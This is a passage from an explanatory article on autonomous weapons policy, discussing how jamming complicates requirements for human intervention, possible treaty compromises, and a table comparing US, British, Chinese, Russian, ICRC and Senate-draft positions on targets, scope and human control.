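The most difficult disagreement is about radio links. Armies want autonomous weapons largely because an enemy can jam the link to an operator. Horowitz calls these weapons increasingly critical for a possible war in the Indo-Pacific, where American forces may lack reliable communications. A treaty that required a supervisor who could always intervene would forbid many of them in the conditions for which armies are buying them. The ICRC considers being unable to stop a weapon a reason not to launch it, but a general who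 keeps losing remotely piloted drones to jamming would see that rule as encouraging the enemy to jam.

A compromise could allow a weapon without a communications link to attack only a narrow class of military objects, in a small area and for a short time. This would suit targets such as a warship at sea or an air-defence radar in a desert better than a lorry on a road that civilians also use.

States could also make a treaty without the main military powers. The countries that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 did so outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined that treaty. A treaty of that kind could be stricter because its opponents would not take part in the negotiations. But it would not bind the countries with the largest programmes, which might sign a weaker text negotiated in the CCW.

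### Which choices each policy leaves to the weapon

None of these policies prohibits a weapon from choosing its own path. They differ on which targets it may choose, over how large an area and for how long it may act on its own, and whether a person must still be able to stop it.

| Policy or proposal | Which object | Where and when | Must a person be able to stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 | Any lawful target, including people, but usually only after senior review | Within the area and time the commander intends | No, except under the exemptions for supervised defence |
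| Senate committee's draft, not yet law | Much the same | Much the same | Yes |
| British policy, 2022 | Depends on the context | Depends on the context | Depends on the context |
| China's paper, 2022 | Any lawful target, if the weapon stays under human control | No fixed limit | Yes, for weapons it calls acceptable |
| Russia's position | Each state decides, within existing law | Each state decides | Each state decides |
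| ICRC's proposal | Military objects only, never people | Strict limits on area, time and scale | Yes |

The CCW has no row because its members have not agreed on any binding limits. Until they do, a commander who wants to send a drone over the valley for five hours has to satisfy the law of war and their own country's rules. A Russian commander would have to follow Russia's rules, while an American commander would need a drone that had passed two senior reviews or received a waiver.
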